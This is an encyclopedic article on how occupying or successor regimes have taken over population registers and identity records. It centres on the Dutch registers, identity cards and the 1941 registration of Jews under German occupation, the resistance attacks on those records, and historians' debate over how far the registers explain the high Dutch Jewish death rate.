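# Population registers and biometric databases taken over by occupying or successor regimes

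## What identity records contain and how they change hands

Governments keep records of the people in their territory to tax, pay, conscript and police them, and to register them to vote. These records range from census returns to fingerprint databases, and many outlast the government that created them. In several well-documented cases, an occupying power, a junta or a genocidal regime took over the records and used them to find people whom earlier officials had listed for other reasons. *Capture* occurs when a record system passes, whether by force, collapse, lawful succession or transfer, to a government or armed group that the people in it did not expect to hold it. A *hostile successor* is a later holder that uses, or would use, the records against those people.

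Rulers have counted their subjects for millennia, but in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson treat the regular collection of uniform data on a whole population as largely an innovation of the modern state, because it needs a trained bureaucracy. They have done much of the research on how such systems came to be used for persecution.

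### Censuses, registers, cards and biometrics

A census counts people at one date, so the addresses in it go out of date as people move. The current international standard is the United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025). The UN's definition, as reported by the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, requires a census to enumerate each person individually, cover everyone in a defined territory, refer to a single moment and recur at fixed intervals, preferably of no more than ten years. Census offices also tend to promise that answering is safe. President Taft declared in a 1910 proclamation, which Seltzer quotes in *Official Statistics and Statistical Ethics*, that nobody could be harmed by supplying the information.

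A *population register* is a continuously updated official record of each resident, usually including their current address. The United Nations' *Methodology and Evaluation of Population Registers and Similar Systems* (1969) describes how one works. Officials first list everyone in an area. Other offices then report each birth, death, adoption, marriage and divorce, and each change of name, occupation or address, and clerks update the register. They archive the records of people who die or move away. The files are indexed by name, street address and serial number, so someone who knows only a street can find out who lives there.

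A United Nations study traced population registers back to Han China in the second century BC and counted sixty-five countries with one at the end of 1967, among them the Netherlands, Rwanda, Afghanistan and Burma. Not all of them began as welfare instruments. An international congress of statisticians recommended in 1872 that municipalities or the police should keep registers, and the UN study described Hong Kong's as purely a control measure. The UN Statistics Division's *Population registers* lists planning, budgeting and taxation first among the uses, but also includes military service, welfare, and police and court reference.

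Censuses and registers have become less distinct since then. According to *Assessing the quality of register based population censuses*, Denmark took the first census drawn wholly from registers in 1980, and Finland, which followed in 1990, cut the cost of its census by more than 90 percent over the decade. Such savings explain much of the appeal of register-based censuses. But the statistics and the address file then come from the same system, whereas an office that runs a questionnaire census can keep its returns separate.

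An *identity card* is a portable copy of a few entries from the official record. Vital Strategies' *Population Register* quotes a World Bank definition under which the register supplies data to the national ID system or exchanges data with it. The holder must usually produce the card on demand, and a soldier at a roadblock can read it without access to any office. Seltzer and Anderson cite a simple early version from the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where officials took a census of the American Indian residents in 1884 and issued brass tags. A tag's shape stood for the tribe, a letter for the band and a number for the man, and a set of books held the matching names. One memoir of the reservation describes an officer walking silently down a line of men and picking out deer poachers by their tags.

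A *biometric database* identifies people by physical features rather than by an assigned identifier. A scanner captures an image of a fingerprint, iris or face, and software reduces it to a *biometric template*, a numerical summary stored with the person's record. At a later scan, the software can compare the new template with a single stored one to check that a card belongs to its bearer, or with every template in the database to identify an unknown person. Searching the whole database makes hiding harder, because people who have destroyed their cards or taken false names can still be identified by their fingerprints.

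These systems become much more powerful when they share an identifier. Østby explains in *Population Registers* that a personal identification number typically combines a date of birth, a code for sex, a sequence number and control digits. Once several agencies use the same number, an official can consult their registers together, so the content of any one register matters less. Norway's 2001 census combined about thirty registers in this way. A biometric template can link records similarly when people have no number or conceal it.

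The Global Health Advocacy Incubator (2022) distinguishes merging data from linking them. Merging puts all of a person's data in one file, which the organisation considers a privacy risk, while linking leaves more of the data with separate agencies. The difference may matter little under a hostile successor regime, since a government that controls every ministry can combine the files itself. *Population Registers, Ethics and Human Rights*, from the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population (IUSSP), reports that registers and digital ID systems increasingly underpin the delivery of social services in many countries, so staying out of them can mean losing access to those services.

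The dangerous entries in these records are *sensitive fields*, which mark a person as a member of a group that may face persecution. In the cases reviewed in *On the Use of Population Data Systems to Target Vulnerable Population Subgroups* (Seltzer 2005), persecutors defined their targets by race or ethnicity, national origin, mother tongue and social class. Form designers cannot predict every field that will become sensitive. Seltzer and Anderson add that persecutors have at times targeted city dwellers, people with advanced education or anyone who could read, and in Afghanistan in 2021 the sensitive field was often a former employer.

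### Four ways a persecutor can use population data

A data system can help a persecutor in ways other than supplying names. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish between the use of macrodata, mesodata, microdata, and the statistical office's staff and expertise. To see what each adds, suppose that a new regime wants to intern a religious minority of 40,000 people in a country of five million.

*Macrodata* are totals for large areas such as provinces and cities. The regime can learn from them, for example, that 30,000 members of the minority live in one province. That figure helps it decide where to build camps and gives its newspapers a number to print, but police cannot use it to find individuals. Statisticians have generally disclaimed responsibility for harm connected with macrodata, which their offices routinely publish.

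*Mesodata* are statistics for areas small enough, such as a street block, that the figures can guide operations on the ground. If a table shows 212 members of a minority on one block and none on the four around it, a commander knows which block to cordon off and search door to door. The boundary with macrodata depends on the setting. A total for a small village may be enough to act on, while a total for a large city is not. Mesodata deserve more attention because the law tends not to cover them. As Seltzer pointed out in 2005, US confidentiality law protected only identifiable individual records, although officials in the United States and elsewhere had used small-area tables to target people for internment or worse.

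*Microdata* are records about identifiable individuals that give details such as name, address and religion. Police who have them can go directly to a person's home without cordoning off the area. They can also find minority families who live among the majority, whom a search of the blocks where the minority is most concentrated would miss. Microdata therefore matter more when the minority is more scattered and assimilated.

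A regime that takes over a register may also gain the staff who know how to run it. If the register is three years out of date and has no column for religion, an experienced director can fix both problems by ordering a new registration and matching it against the old address file. Seltzer and Anderson found that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal seemed to do more than ideology, patriotism or fear to draw officials into such work, though they warned that their twentieth-century cases might not be representative. In France and Norway during the Second World War, they write, the heads of statistical agencies themselves proposed major new data collections that would have exposed vulnerable people to further risk.

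The same article lists ten documented cases, which involve either actual misuse or attempts to extend a data system where misuse was highly likely. Six are from the Holocaust, including cases in Germany, Poland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The other four are the treatment of American Indians in the nineteenth century, the internment of Japanese Americans, the forced migration of minorities in Stalin's Soviet Union, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994. A longer list of suspected cases, with weaker evidence, includes apartheid South Africa and Soviet-dominated eastern Europe.

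Ten cases from such different governments show that the danger is not limited to one ideology or technology, but they cannot be used to estimate how often data systems are used in atrocities. The cases come from a search that started with known atrocities and looked for data systems in them, rather than from a survey of all countries with data systems. Sixty-five registers were in operation by 1967, and presumably the large majority were never used in an atrocity.

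### Misuse by the builder and misuse by a successor

Some of the ten cases concern a government that used its own records against its residents. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps based on the 1940 census showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block, and it sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal and internment. In August 1943, under a wartime law that had suspended census confidentiality, it also gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*.

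That was a grave abuse, but it differs from capture because the people who answered the census in 1940 still faced the same government, under the same constitution, in 1943. They could in principle hold it to its promises, and lawmakers did restore the protection in 1947. Capture removes even that recourse, because the new holder is not bound by the earlier law, however strict, or by the scruples of the officials who gathered the data. Seltzer and Anderson observe that confidentiality laws which work well in normal times give way in a national crisis, and that they are even less secure when a foreign power controls the country.

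Capture of records by a new regime is sometimes hard to distinguish from misuse by the regime that created them. A party that takes office legally, as the Nazis did in 1933, inherits its predecessors' files, and many of the same officials continue to maintain them. A case counts as capture if the regime changed between the collection of the data and their use.

### Routes of capture

Records have reached hostile successors by at least six routes.

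| Route | How the records pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military occupation | A foreign power takes over the administration, often with the staff still at their desks | The Netherlands, 1940 |
| Collapse | The government falls, and its offices and equipment go to whoever takes the capital | Afghanistan, 2021 |
| Coup | Officers seize the ministries, and with them files built under civilian rule | Myanmar, 2021 |
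| Decolonisation | A new state takes over the colonial register as part of ordinary government | Rwanda, 1962 |
| Lawful succession | A new regime takes office legally and inherits the police and their files | Germany, 1933 |
| Transfer by a third party | A host government or agency passes records to the state that people fled | Data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh |

How a regime acquires the records affects whether it also gets people who can use them. An occupier that keeps the civil service in place gets its expertise as well as the files, while an insurgent army that takes over abandoned offices may get the machines but nobody who can run them.

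Registers change hands least dramatically through decolonisation, because a new state needs a working administration and has good reason to keep the register. According to the United Nations study, for example, Somalia in 1967 kept a register only in the districts that Italy had once ruled. Japan's registration systems in Taiwan and Korea also survived the end of Japanese rule. Seltzer and Anderson note that these systems later helped researchers document the effect of family-planning programmes, but leave open whether the authoritarian governments of the two territories also used the systems for repression.

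Successor regimes do not always keep up the registers they inherit. The communist governments of eastern Europe used population registers for control as well as administration, and the regimes that replaced them have mostly not maintained those registers, according to Østby.

### Was the record used, and did it matter?

Every case of capture raises the separate questions of whether the hostile successor used the record and whether the harm would have been smaller without it.

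A regime's possession of a register is weak evidence that the regime used it. Scientific American reported that Anderson and Seltzer, even with the 1943 memos, could not say whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the Washington list. Better evidence would be an arrest order that cites the register, a list that reproduces the register's errors, or testimony from the clerks who compiled such a list.

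It is harder to know what would have happened without the records, because persecutors can also pay informers, rely on neighbours or order people to register again. They may also be able to use other official lists. In Sri Lanka in 1983, anti-Tamil rioters apparently found their victims' homes and businesses with lists generated from voting and tax records. Seltzer and Anderson mention this episode but exclude it from their ten cases because it involved a different type of data system.

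The two authors argue that in many large-scale abuses, statistical systems and methods are a necessary part of defining, finding and attacking a dispersed population. They also make a more cautious claim, that an abuse may well go ahead without the data but less efficiently, so that some people survive who would otherwise have died. Historical cases can test this second claim. If it is right, people outside the records should survive more often than comparable people inside them, and places with better records should lose a larger share of the targeted group.

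It is difficult to isolate a register's effect by comparing people or towns, because they often differ in other ways. Those who avoid registration may also have more money, better contacts or earlier warning, and a town with an excellent register often has an efficient police force as well. Evidence that a register was used can also exist without a clear account of its effect. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson considered it established that the organisers of the Rwandan genocide had used the population register, but its precise role had not yet been studied in detail.

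## The Dutch population registers under German occupation, 1940 to 1945

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940 and defeated it within a week. The queen and her ministers fled to Britain, and Hitler appointed the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart as the country's civilian governor. According to the German history-teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte, about 2,000 officials then supervised the Dutch administration, most of which kept working. The administration included the State Inspectorate of Population Registers in The Hague, which oversaw one of the most advanced registration systems in Europe. Over the next two years, the inspectorate's staff and town halls across the country added several new records to that system, and the German police used the expanded system to deport the country's Jews.

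### The register before May 1940

Every Dutch municipality had kept a population register under uniform rules since 1850. The International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources* describes the early volumes as giving each household a double page, with the head of the household first and the other members below. Clerks entered each person's date and place of birth, marital status, occupation and religion, and later noted any changes. Loose family cards replaced the bound volumes in the early twentieth century, and in 1938 municipalities switched to a *personal card* for each resident. Residents had to report changes of address and marital status. The cards stayed in the town halls, and an inspectorate checked that municipalities kept them properly.

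H. W. Methorst, director-general of the Central Bureau of Statistics and for some years also head of the inspectorate, was behind the reform. Seltzer and Anderson quote his 1938 claim that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave", which he thought would simplify municipal administration and help social research. He and his colleague Jacob Lentz had already explained the idea to German readers in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936). They compared the register to a collection of "paper people" who stood in for the real ones, so that the authorities could learn whatever they wished about anyone. They listed the record of each person's successive addresses among the register's advantages over a census.

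Clerks had recorded religion in the register as an ordinary household detail since the mid-nineteenth century, most likely because much of Dutch society was organised along denominational lines. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) mentions this division among historians' explanations of how the country behaved under occupation. For Jews, the entry showed membership of the Dutch or the Portuguese Israelite congregation, not descent, so a person with four Jewish grandparents who belonged to no congregation was not listed as a Jew.

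This register was separate from the records that officials created during the occupation, though popular accounts often merge them. For instance, *The Netherlands During the Holocaust*, on the teaching site Consider the Source New York, credits Lentz with a registry and identity-card system that documented "citizens' racial backgrounds". No such system existed when the Germans arrived, and the Dutch did not have to own identity papers before the war.

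| Record | Introduced | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal population register | 1850, with individual cards from 1938 | Address, family details, occupation, religion |
| Registration of everyone with a Jewish grandparent | January 1941 | Descent, marriage, congregation |
| Municipal lists of Jewish residents | From January 1941, again in 1942 | Names and current addresses |
| Compulsory identity card | April 1941 | Photograph, fingerprint, a J for Jews |
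| Central file of identity-card duplicates | August 1941 | Photograph and signature of each cardholder |
| National card index of Jews | 1941 | Registration details, with a copy for the deportation office |

Only the record in the first row was captured in the strict sense. The occupiers had the others made, but they could do so quickly because the first one existed and its staff knew how to use it.

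### The identity card and its duplicate

In October 1940 the German authorities ordered every Dutch person over fourteen to carry an identity card and gave the design to Lentz, according to DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*. Lentz, a former clerk at The Hague's town hall, had succeeded Methorst as head of the inspectorate. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes him as obsessed with making the card technically advanced. He chose a purple ink for the background pattern that became invisible under a quartz lamp, so an inspector could spot an imitation in ordinary ink. Acetone damaged the printed text, which made it hard to wash out an entry and write in another. The card also had a photograph and a print of the right index finger. Experts in Germany judged it considerably harder to forge than the German card.

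According to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, people had to have an identity card from April 1941 and carry it at all times from 1 January 1942. Officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews, so any Dutch policeman or German guard could recognise a Jew from the card without consulting a register.

Lentz also set up a central file against which the police could check identity cards. From August 1941 it was kept in the Kleykamp villa in The Hague, and it contained a duplicate record for every card issued, with the holder's photograph and signature. The Sicherheitspolizei, the German security police, had free access and could compare the photograph on a suspect card with the one on file. Even a flawless forgery in an invented name would fail this check, because the file had no duplicate for it.

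### The registration of 1941

Officials in the province of Zeeland began making lists of Jews in June 1940, before there was a decree, and in July one of Seyss-Inquart's four commissioners called for a registration of all Jews by name. The fullest account of what followed is *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (2009) by the historian Tammes, who worked through the surviving letters between mayors and the inspectorate.

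The occupiers first considered compiling a separate register of Jews, the *Judenprotokoll*, from the municipal cards. Mayors would have had to keep it up to date, and Jews would not have needed to cooperate. Lentz advised against it because the cards showed only congregation membership, and it would take years to work out from older registers how many Jewish grandparents each person had. He also warned that the security police did not know how to run a register and would soon have it in disorder. Tammes takes this account from recollections in Lentz's post-war purge file, so Lentz had a strong motive to shape it. But his first objection was correct, because the congregation membership that the Dutch had recorded for ninety years did not match the persecutors' definition of a Jew, which was based on grandparents.

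In January 1941, Seyss-Inquart issued Decree 6/1941, which required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their mayor within a month. Lentz wrote the detailed instructions. The classification followed Germany's Nuremberg race laws of 1935. A person with three or four Jewish grandparents counted as a "full" Jew, as did a person with two who was married to a Jew or belonged to a Jewish congregation. Other people with two Jewish grandparents were "half" Jews, and those with one were "quarter" Jews.

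Very few people failed to register. Many assumed that the authorities could easily find the same information in government records or the congregations' registers, and that relatives, colleagues and neighbours knew who was Jewish anyway. The existing register could not have replaced the new registration, but it helped because people thought it pointless to hide information they believed the authorities already had.

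The form had twenty questions. The historian Jacques Presser later called it a complete description of a person that lacked only a fingerprint and a portrait. Municipal staff checked the answers against the personal card in the pre-war register, and the mayor wrote the classification in the top right-hand corner.

Returns came in slowly at first. By 24 February, the original deadline, only 4 percent of the municipalities that had anyone to report had replied to the inspectorate. A month later three-quarters of those with Jewish residents had replied, and by early May only twelve of the country's 1,050 municipalities had not. Amsterdam, which had extra time, had delivered 85,516 forms. Tammes found no signs of sabotage in the delays. Many people had handed in their forms at the last moment, and some town halls were waiting for supplies of the receipts they had to issue. At least three municipalities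 did not subscribe to the official gazette that printed the instructions, and at least seven had not read it properly.

Lentz's office checked the returns closely. Of 526 municipalities that sent in forms, 324 received a list of faults on a standard sheet with eleven boxes to tick. The most common fault was that the mayor's initials were missing. Lentz told 83 municipalities to supply or correct a racial classification, and all of them did so promptly. In May 1941 a German official who had supervised the work wrote that the municipalities and the inspectorate had been loyal and had taken great trouble.

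Lentz rented a Hollerith machine, which sorted and counted punched cards, to process the results. Croes gives a total of 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis classed 140,001 as "full" Jews. Planners had expected between 200,000 and 250,000 registrations. Lentz attributed the gap to a poor estimate, not to tens of thousands of people failing to register. In his view, the estimate had relied on vague information about immigrants and people of mixed descent, and had made too little allowance for an ageing community with few births.

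Lentz's superiors were evidently not quite satisfied. In March 1942, on German instructions, he asked mayors to search their municipalities' personal cards for members of a Jewish congregation, names that sounded Jewish and relatives of known Jews. This was the only time officials were told to use the old religion field to search for people nationwide. Tammes could not establish how many mayors did the search or how many people they found, but the town of Alkmaar sent in a single form.

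### From forms to deportation lists

Clerks copied each person's classification onto their municipal card, marked the cards of Jews with a J, and attached a small clip to the top of the cards of "full" Jews so that anyone who opened a drawer could find them at once. The forms went to The Hague, where the inspectorate made a special card index in two copies. One copy was for the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, nominally an office for Jewish emigration, which selected people to send to Westerbork, the transit camp for the trains to the east. Twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans passed orders to the Jewish population, helped prepare the index. By October 1941 the Zentralstelle had the personal details of those registered.

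The security police did not want to wait that long, so they began demanding lists of Jewish residents directly from the municipalities, province by province. Croes dates the demands to January 1941 in Overijssel, Zeeland and Zuid-Holland, March in Friesland and Noord-Holland, June in Utrecht and October in Limburg. In Gelderland, the German currency police made the demand in April. In the small town of Middelharnis, the local military commander demanded one list in March and another in September. Several German agencies were collecting the same names at the same time, and the municipalities supplied them all.

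The pre-war register was most useful to the deportation office for keeping these addresses current. In August 1941 the mayors of Friesland were asked to tell the security police within twenty-four hours whenever a Jewish resident moved. From October Jews throughout the country needed a permit to change address, and mayors had to tell the local police about anyone who moved without one. The police ordered fresh lists in 1942, beginning in February with Noord-Holland and Zeeland, probably to check addresses before forcing the Jews of those provinces to move to Amsterdam. Zuid-Holland received the order in May and the remaining provinces in June. The lists had to be alphabetical, in German and in five copies, and reach the Zentralstelle by 15 July 1942.

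The trains from Westerbork to the death camps began running in the same month. Most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or were there when the police came for them. In total, the Germans deported about 107,000 people from the Netherlands and murdered about 102,000 of them. Historians disagree about how many would have survived if the records had been worse.

The Germans exempted Jews married to non-Jews from deportation. The 1941 registration forms indicated that 18,886 "full" Jews were in such marriages, but the inspectorate distrusted the figure because many people had misunderstood the questions about their spouse. In September 1942 Jews in mixed marriages had to make a new declaration, and by late November only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the forms and the count, the discrepancy might have gone unnoticed and several thousand more people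 might have qualified for exemption. The count could therefore have led to more deaths, though this depends on how strictly officials would otherwise have checked each claim.

The registration also produced figures that German officials used outside the Netherlands. The minutes of the Wannsee Conference, the January 1942 meeting at which German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, list 160,800 Jews for the Netherlands. That number still included people with a single Jewish grandparent, whom the conference decided not to deport for the time being.

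Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map, dated May 1941, that used dots to show where the city's Jews lived. The map is a clear example of mesodata. Lernen aus der Geschichte links it to German plans for a ghetto, for which municipal staff had counted residents of the Jewish faith, while Tammes describes it as a product of the 1941 registration. The dates fit either account, since Amsterdam had sent in its forms by 2 May. The political scientist James Scott suggests that the map made it easier to round people up. Tammes thinks the map was so deadly only because the Amsterdam police, under a collaborating chief, also had addresses and went to thousands of homes in the evenings.

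Lentz's office also registered Roma and Sinti. Seltzer and Anderson report that by early 1941 he had adapted the general system to create special registers for both Jews and "Gypsies". They say these registers and the related identity cards played an important part in the arrests that preceded deportation, and they judge that the Roma and Sinti fared, if anything, worse than the Jews. Tammes's evidence suggests that "adapted" is too simple a description of the Jewish registration, because most of the new information came from the people who registered, and the old system made it possible to check that information and keep it current.

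### Forgery, arson and an air raid

People in hiding needed identity papers that would pass inspection. The artist Gerrit Jan van der Veen and others founded the Persoonsbewijzencentrale (identity card centre) in July 1942, and it printed about 80,000 false cards by the end of the war, according to TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp*. A second forging centre operated from Nijmegen. Other forgers altered genuine cards. Alice Cohn, a German Jewish graphic artist who had fled to the Netherlands in 1936, swapped photographs, changed details and filled in blank documents. The National Holocaust Museum credits her with saving hundreds of people.

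A false identity card was safer if it matched the municipal register, and some civil servants were willing to arrange that. In Amsterdam, a resistance group led by Jan Hemelrijk reached an understanding with the register's director. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Fatsoenlijk land*, Hemelrijk would arrive with forged personal cards and leave with genuine ones. But the duplicates in Lentz's central file in The Hague remained unchanged, so a check at Kleykamp, where the file was kept, could still expose someone whose identity card matched the municipal entry.

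A resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus made false identity cards and feared that checks against the Amsterdam population register would expose the forgeries, so it decided to destroy the records. On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine of its members entered the register in police uniforms and overpowered the guards. They emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured fuel over the papers and set explosives. The Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* puts the permanent loss at only 15 percent of the data. The disorder may have helped more than the fire, because staff could not use the archive for a long time, and those in touch with the resistance added false entries as they restored it.

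An informer soon betrayed the group, and that July the Germans shot twelve people for their part in the attack. By then the deportations had been going on for a year. The raid came too late for most of the Jews whose cards were in the building, though it may have helped people already in hiding.

Kleykamp had guards and a moat, so the resistance could not destroy it on its own. In December 1943 Pierre Louis d'Aulnis de Bourouill, an agent who had parachuted into the country that summer, passed on a request for the Royal Air Force to bomb it. He explained in his telegram that the duplicates kept there made lasting forgery impossible. Once they were gone, the resistance could falsify the municipal registers and turn many people in hiding into legal residents.

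Six Mosquito fighter-bombers attacked the Kleykamp building on 11 April 1944, shortly before three in the afternoon, dropping their bombs from below roof height. The planners had chosen a working day so that cabinets would be open and papers would be on the desks, where they would burn, but this also meant that the building was full of staff. The raid killed 59 people, or 61 according to TracesOfWar's *Memorial Kleykamp Bombing*. The planners had assumed that the employees were collaborators, but only a few were. The Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* reports that some of the dead had been secretly altering documents to spoil German checks. The part of the resistance that asked for the raid had not known about them.

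The bombs wrecked the building but destroyed less than half of the duplicate file. Many papers survived in fire-resistant cabinets, and the Germans spent the following weeks digging them out and moving them elsewhere. The deportation of the Jews was already over by the time of the raid. Critics later asked why the raid had not come sooner, and whether bombing on a working day had gained enough to justify the deaths.

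Even so, the Anne Frank House concludes that the raid made it much easier to forge cards and look after people in hiding. That is plausible even though more than half the file survived, because a missing duplicate no longer proved that a card was false. Most of the people who benefited were probably not Jewish. Croes cites an estimate by the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller that 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men hid from forced labour in Germany between mid-1943 and the end of the war.

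The sources disagree about what happened to the 1941 registration forms, which the inspectorate also kept. Tammes writes that the bombing destroyed most of them, whereas Croes writes that the Dutch government destroyed them after the liberation. Some were certainly at Kleykamp. The Van Gybland Oosterhoff collection, in *Bombing of Kleijkamp*, includes papers that people picked up in the street after the raid, apparently including registration forms in the name of Betje Cohen. Both accounts could be partly right if the government destroyed the forms that survived the fire.

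### The marked cards and their maker

When the Dutch government returned in 1945, every surviving population register card for a Jewish resident was still marked with a J. At the end of April 1946 the central authorities told municipalities to send in the marked cards for destruction. Croes infers that the government did not want incriminating material in its archives. The order removed a ready-made list of Jews and much of the evidence of how officials had compiled it.

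Many municipalities had kept duplicates of the lists they made for the German police in 1941 and 1942, and nobody had told them to send the duplicates in. Decades later, Croes and Tammes found lists for 306 of the 496 municipalities that had Jewish residents in October 1941. They compared the 126,619 names on these lists with a memorial book of the dead to work out who had survived.

Lentz applied to resign in 1943 but was refused, according to EHRI's *Stukken betreffende de afwijzing van de ontslagaanvrage van J.L. Lentz*, an entry in a catalogue of Holocaust archives. After the war the Dutch authorities investigated him in their purge of officials, and the file with his recollections is now in the National Archives.

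## How much the Dutch registers explain the death rate

About 27 percent of the 140,000 people in the Netherlands whom the Nazis classed as "full" Jews survived the occupation. Croes compares this with survival rates of 60 percent among about 66,000 Jews in Belgium and 75 percent among about 320,000 in France. At the Belgian death rate, about 56,000 Jews in the Netherlands would have died instead of 102,000. Historians have long tried to explain the additional 46,000 deaths, and one of the most common explanations is the quality of Dutch records.

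Belgium is the closest comparison to the Netherlands. Griffioen and Zeller (1998), in *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas*, chose it because the two countries were in similar positions when the occupation began. Both were small constitutional monarchies with a parliamentary tradition, and in both the existing civil service kept working under German supervision. France is harder to compare because it kept its own government, at Vichy, which could bargain with the Germans over whom to deport.

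### The case for the registers

As Croes summarises it, the historian Hans Blom's 1987 explanation of the death rate gave most weight to the thoroughness of the Dutch bureaucracy, especially the almost complete registration of the population and the hard-to-forge identity card. Belgians and the French had a tradition of evading the state, so their governments registered people less efficiently. In a 1997 book, Bob Moore also thought that Dutch officials had helped the Germans mainly through population registration.

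The Germans relied on registered addresses for both summonses and arrests, so the records could have led to deaths. For this reason Tammes, whose 2009 article is otherwise sceptical, thinks registration contributed to the high Dutch death rate.

Belgium and France also registered their Jews. According to Tammes, Belgian municipalities called on Jews to register in the winter of 1940–41, made out cards for them, and reported their changes of address to the German security police. Antwerp hired forty temporary staff and updated its cards daily from the city's population register. Griffioen and Zeller estimate that about 2,000 people escaped the Belgian registration, which counted 52,000. In France, the official in charge of Jewish affairs suspected that a tenth of the Jews had not registered, and the provincial records had many gaps, but the Paris police kept their Jewish register up to date.

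Tammes concludes that these differences were too small to explain such different death rates. This is a fair objection to any account in which the Dutch had lists and their neighbours did not. It weakens Blom's argument less, because Blom also relied on the general population register and the identity card. Tammes did not measure the effect of those records, which mattered most to people trying to live under a false name.

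Antwerp provides some evidence in Blom's favour. About 65 percent of its Jews died, compared with 37 percent in Brussels and 35 percent in Liège. Tammes reports that the historian Lieven Saerens attributes this partly to Antwerp's earlier registration of foreign Jews and its more careful record-keeping when Jews collected their yellow stars. But the Antwerp police were also more willing than the Brussels police to help with arrests, so we cannot tell from the city's death rate how much harm the records did on their own.

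### Rival explanations

Griffioen and Zeller later extended their comparison to France in *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure. They attribute much of the difference in death rates to who ran the occupation. The generals who governed Belgium and occupied France worried about public order and the war economy. In the Netherlands, Seyss-Inquart answered directly to Hitler, and his police chief, Hanns Rauter, took orders from the SS leader Heinrich Himmler. Rauter had about 4,700 German policemen, while Belgium had about 1,800, most of them under army command. The military government in Belgium also exempted the country's roughly 4,000 Jewish citizens from deportation until September 1943. In France, the Vichy government helped arrest foreign Jews in the summer of 1942 but then suspended mass arrests, and thirty trains allotted for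 that October went unused.

The German police also carried out the deportations differently in Belgium and the Netherlands. In both countries, about half of those who received a written summons ignored it. The police in Belgium responded with violent roundups in August and September 1942, which drove most of the remaining Jews into hiding. In the Netherlands, they mixed threats with deception. They let the Amsterdam Jewish Council hand out temporary exemptions, which covered up to 46,000 people by December 1942. Many of those exempted stayed at their legal addresses, and the police arrested them there as the exemptions lapsed. The Germans also took more than 20,000 people, about a fifth of all those deported, from Jewish labour camps, hospitals, orphanages and homes for the elderly, along with the families of the men in the camps.

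Help with hiding came later in the Netherlands than in Belgium. Belgian men began evading forced labour in Germany in October 1942, and the networks that formed to hide them could also hide Jews. Comparable Dutch networks appeared about eight months later, after most of the Dutch Jews who would die had been sent to the camps.

Geography is a more doubtful explanation. Blom pointed out that the Netherlands was crowded, had few forests and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller reply that hundreds of thousands of Dutch men later found places to hide from forced labour. Croes counters that better terrain might still have saved Jews who found no refuge. Griffioen and Zeller also calculate that fewer than a tenth of Belgian Jews escaped the Germans for good by fleeing to France in May 1940, which an older theory had given as the reason Belgian Jews survived.

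Griffioen and Zeller quantify only one of these causes. Dutch regular police arrested about 19 percent of the country's Jews, and Belgian police helped to arrest about 7 percent of Belgium's. The difference of 12 percentage points is about a third of the 35-point gap between the two death rates, so they attribute a third of the gap to the Dutch police. This assumes that nobody else would have caught the people the Dutch police arrested. The explanation also fits poorly with France, where the regular police delivered at least 61 percent of the victims but the death rate was the lowest of the three countries.

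Their EHRI conclusions do not list registration among the main causes, though Tammes notes that their 2008 dissertation treated it as an important factor. The two may be less inconsistent than they look, because summonses and evening arrests worked only if the police had current addresses, and a temporary exemption kept people within reach only because the authorities knew where they lived. Much of the damage therefore probably came from the German methods and the Dutch records together, and should not be attributed entirely to either.

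### Survival from town to town

In their joint 2004 dissertation, Croes and Tammes compared Dutch towns rather than countries, to find out why Jews survived much more often in some towns than in others. They used a computer to match the recovered municipal lists against the memorial book of the dead by date of birth and the first two letters of each person's first name and surname. They counted anyone without a match as a survivor, so one wrong digit in a date of birth could cause a victim to be counted as a survivor. This probably explains why their average survival rate, 29.6 percent, is 2.5 points above the accepted national figure.

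| Province | Jewish residents, October 1941 | Survived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drenthe | 2,498 | 20.0 |
| Groningen | 4,708 | 22.1 |
| Noord-Holland | 87,566 | 26.6 |
| Zuid-Holland | 25,648 | 32.4 |
| Friesland | 852 | 33.8 |
| Gelderland | 6,642 | 38.9 |
| Overijssel | 4,385 | 43.3 |
| Noord-Brabant | 2,281 | 48.1 |
| Limburg | 1,441 | 48.8 |
| Utrecht | 3,802 | 51.1 |
| Zeeland | 174 | 55.8 |

Zeeland had the highest survival rate even though its officials were the first to list Jews, but it had very few Jewish residents. Comparisons between larger communities are more informative. In Enschede, 52 percent of 1,264 Jews survived, while in Winschoten only 12 percent of 430 did. Amsterdam had more than half the country's Jews, and its survival rate of about 25 percent pulled the national average down.

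To explain the variation, Croes and Tammes ran a multilevel analysis, which statistically separates the influence of a person's own traits from that of the town and the wider district. They limited it to the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents, because in smaller places a few deaths could move the rate from very low to very high.

Jews survived less often in towns where more of the local police were pro-German, which the researchers measured by post-war dismissals. They also survived less often where people rarely married outside their own denomination. Survival was higher in towns with more Catholics and in towns with more Jewish converts to Christianity, whose contacts may have helped other Jews find shelter. Survival was lower where the deportations began later, which Croes cannot readily explain.

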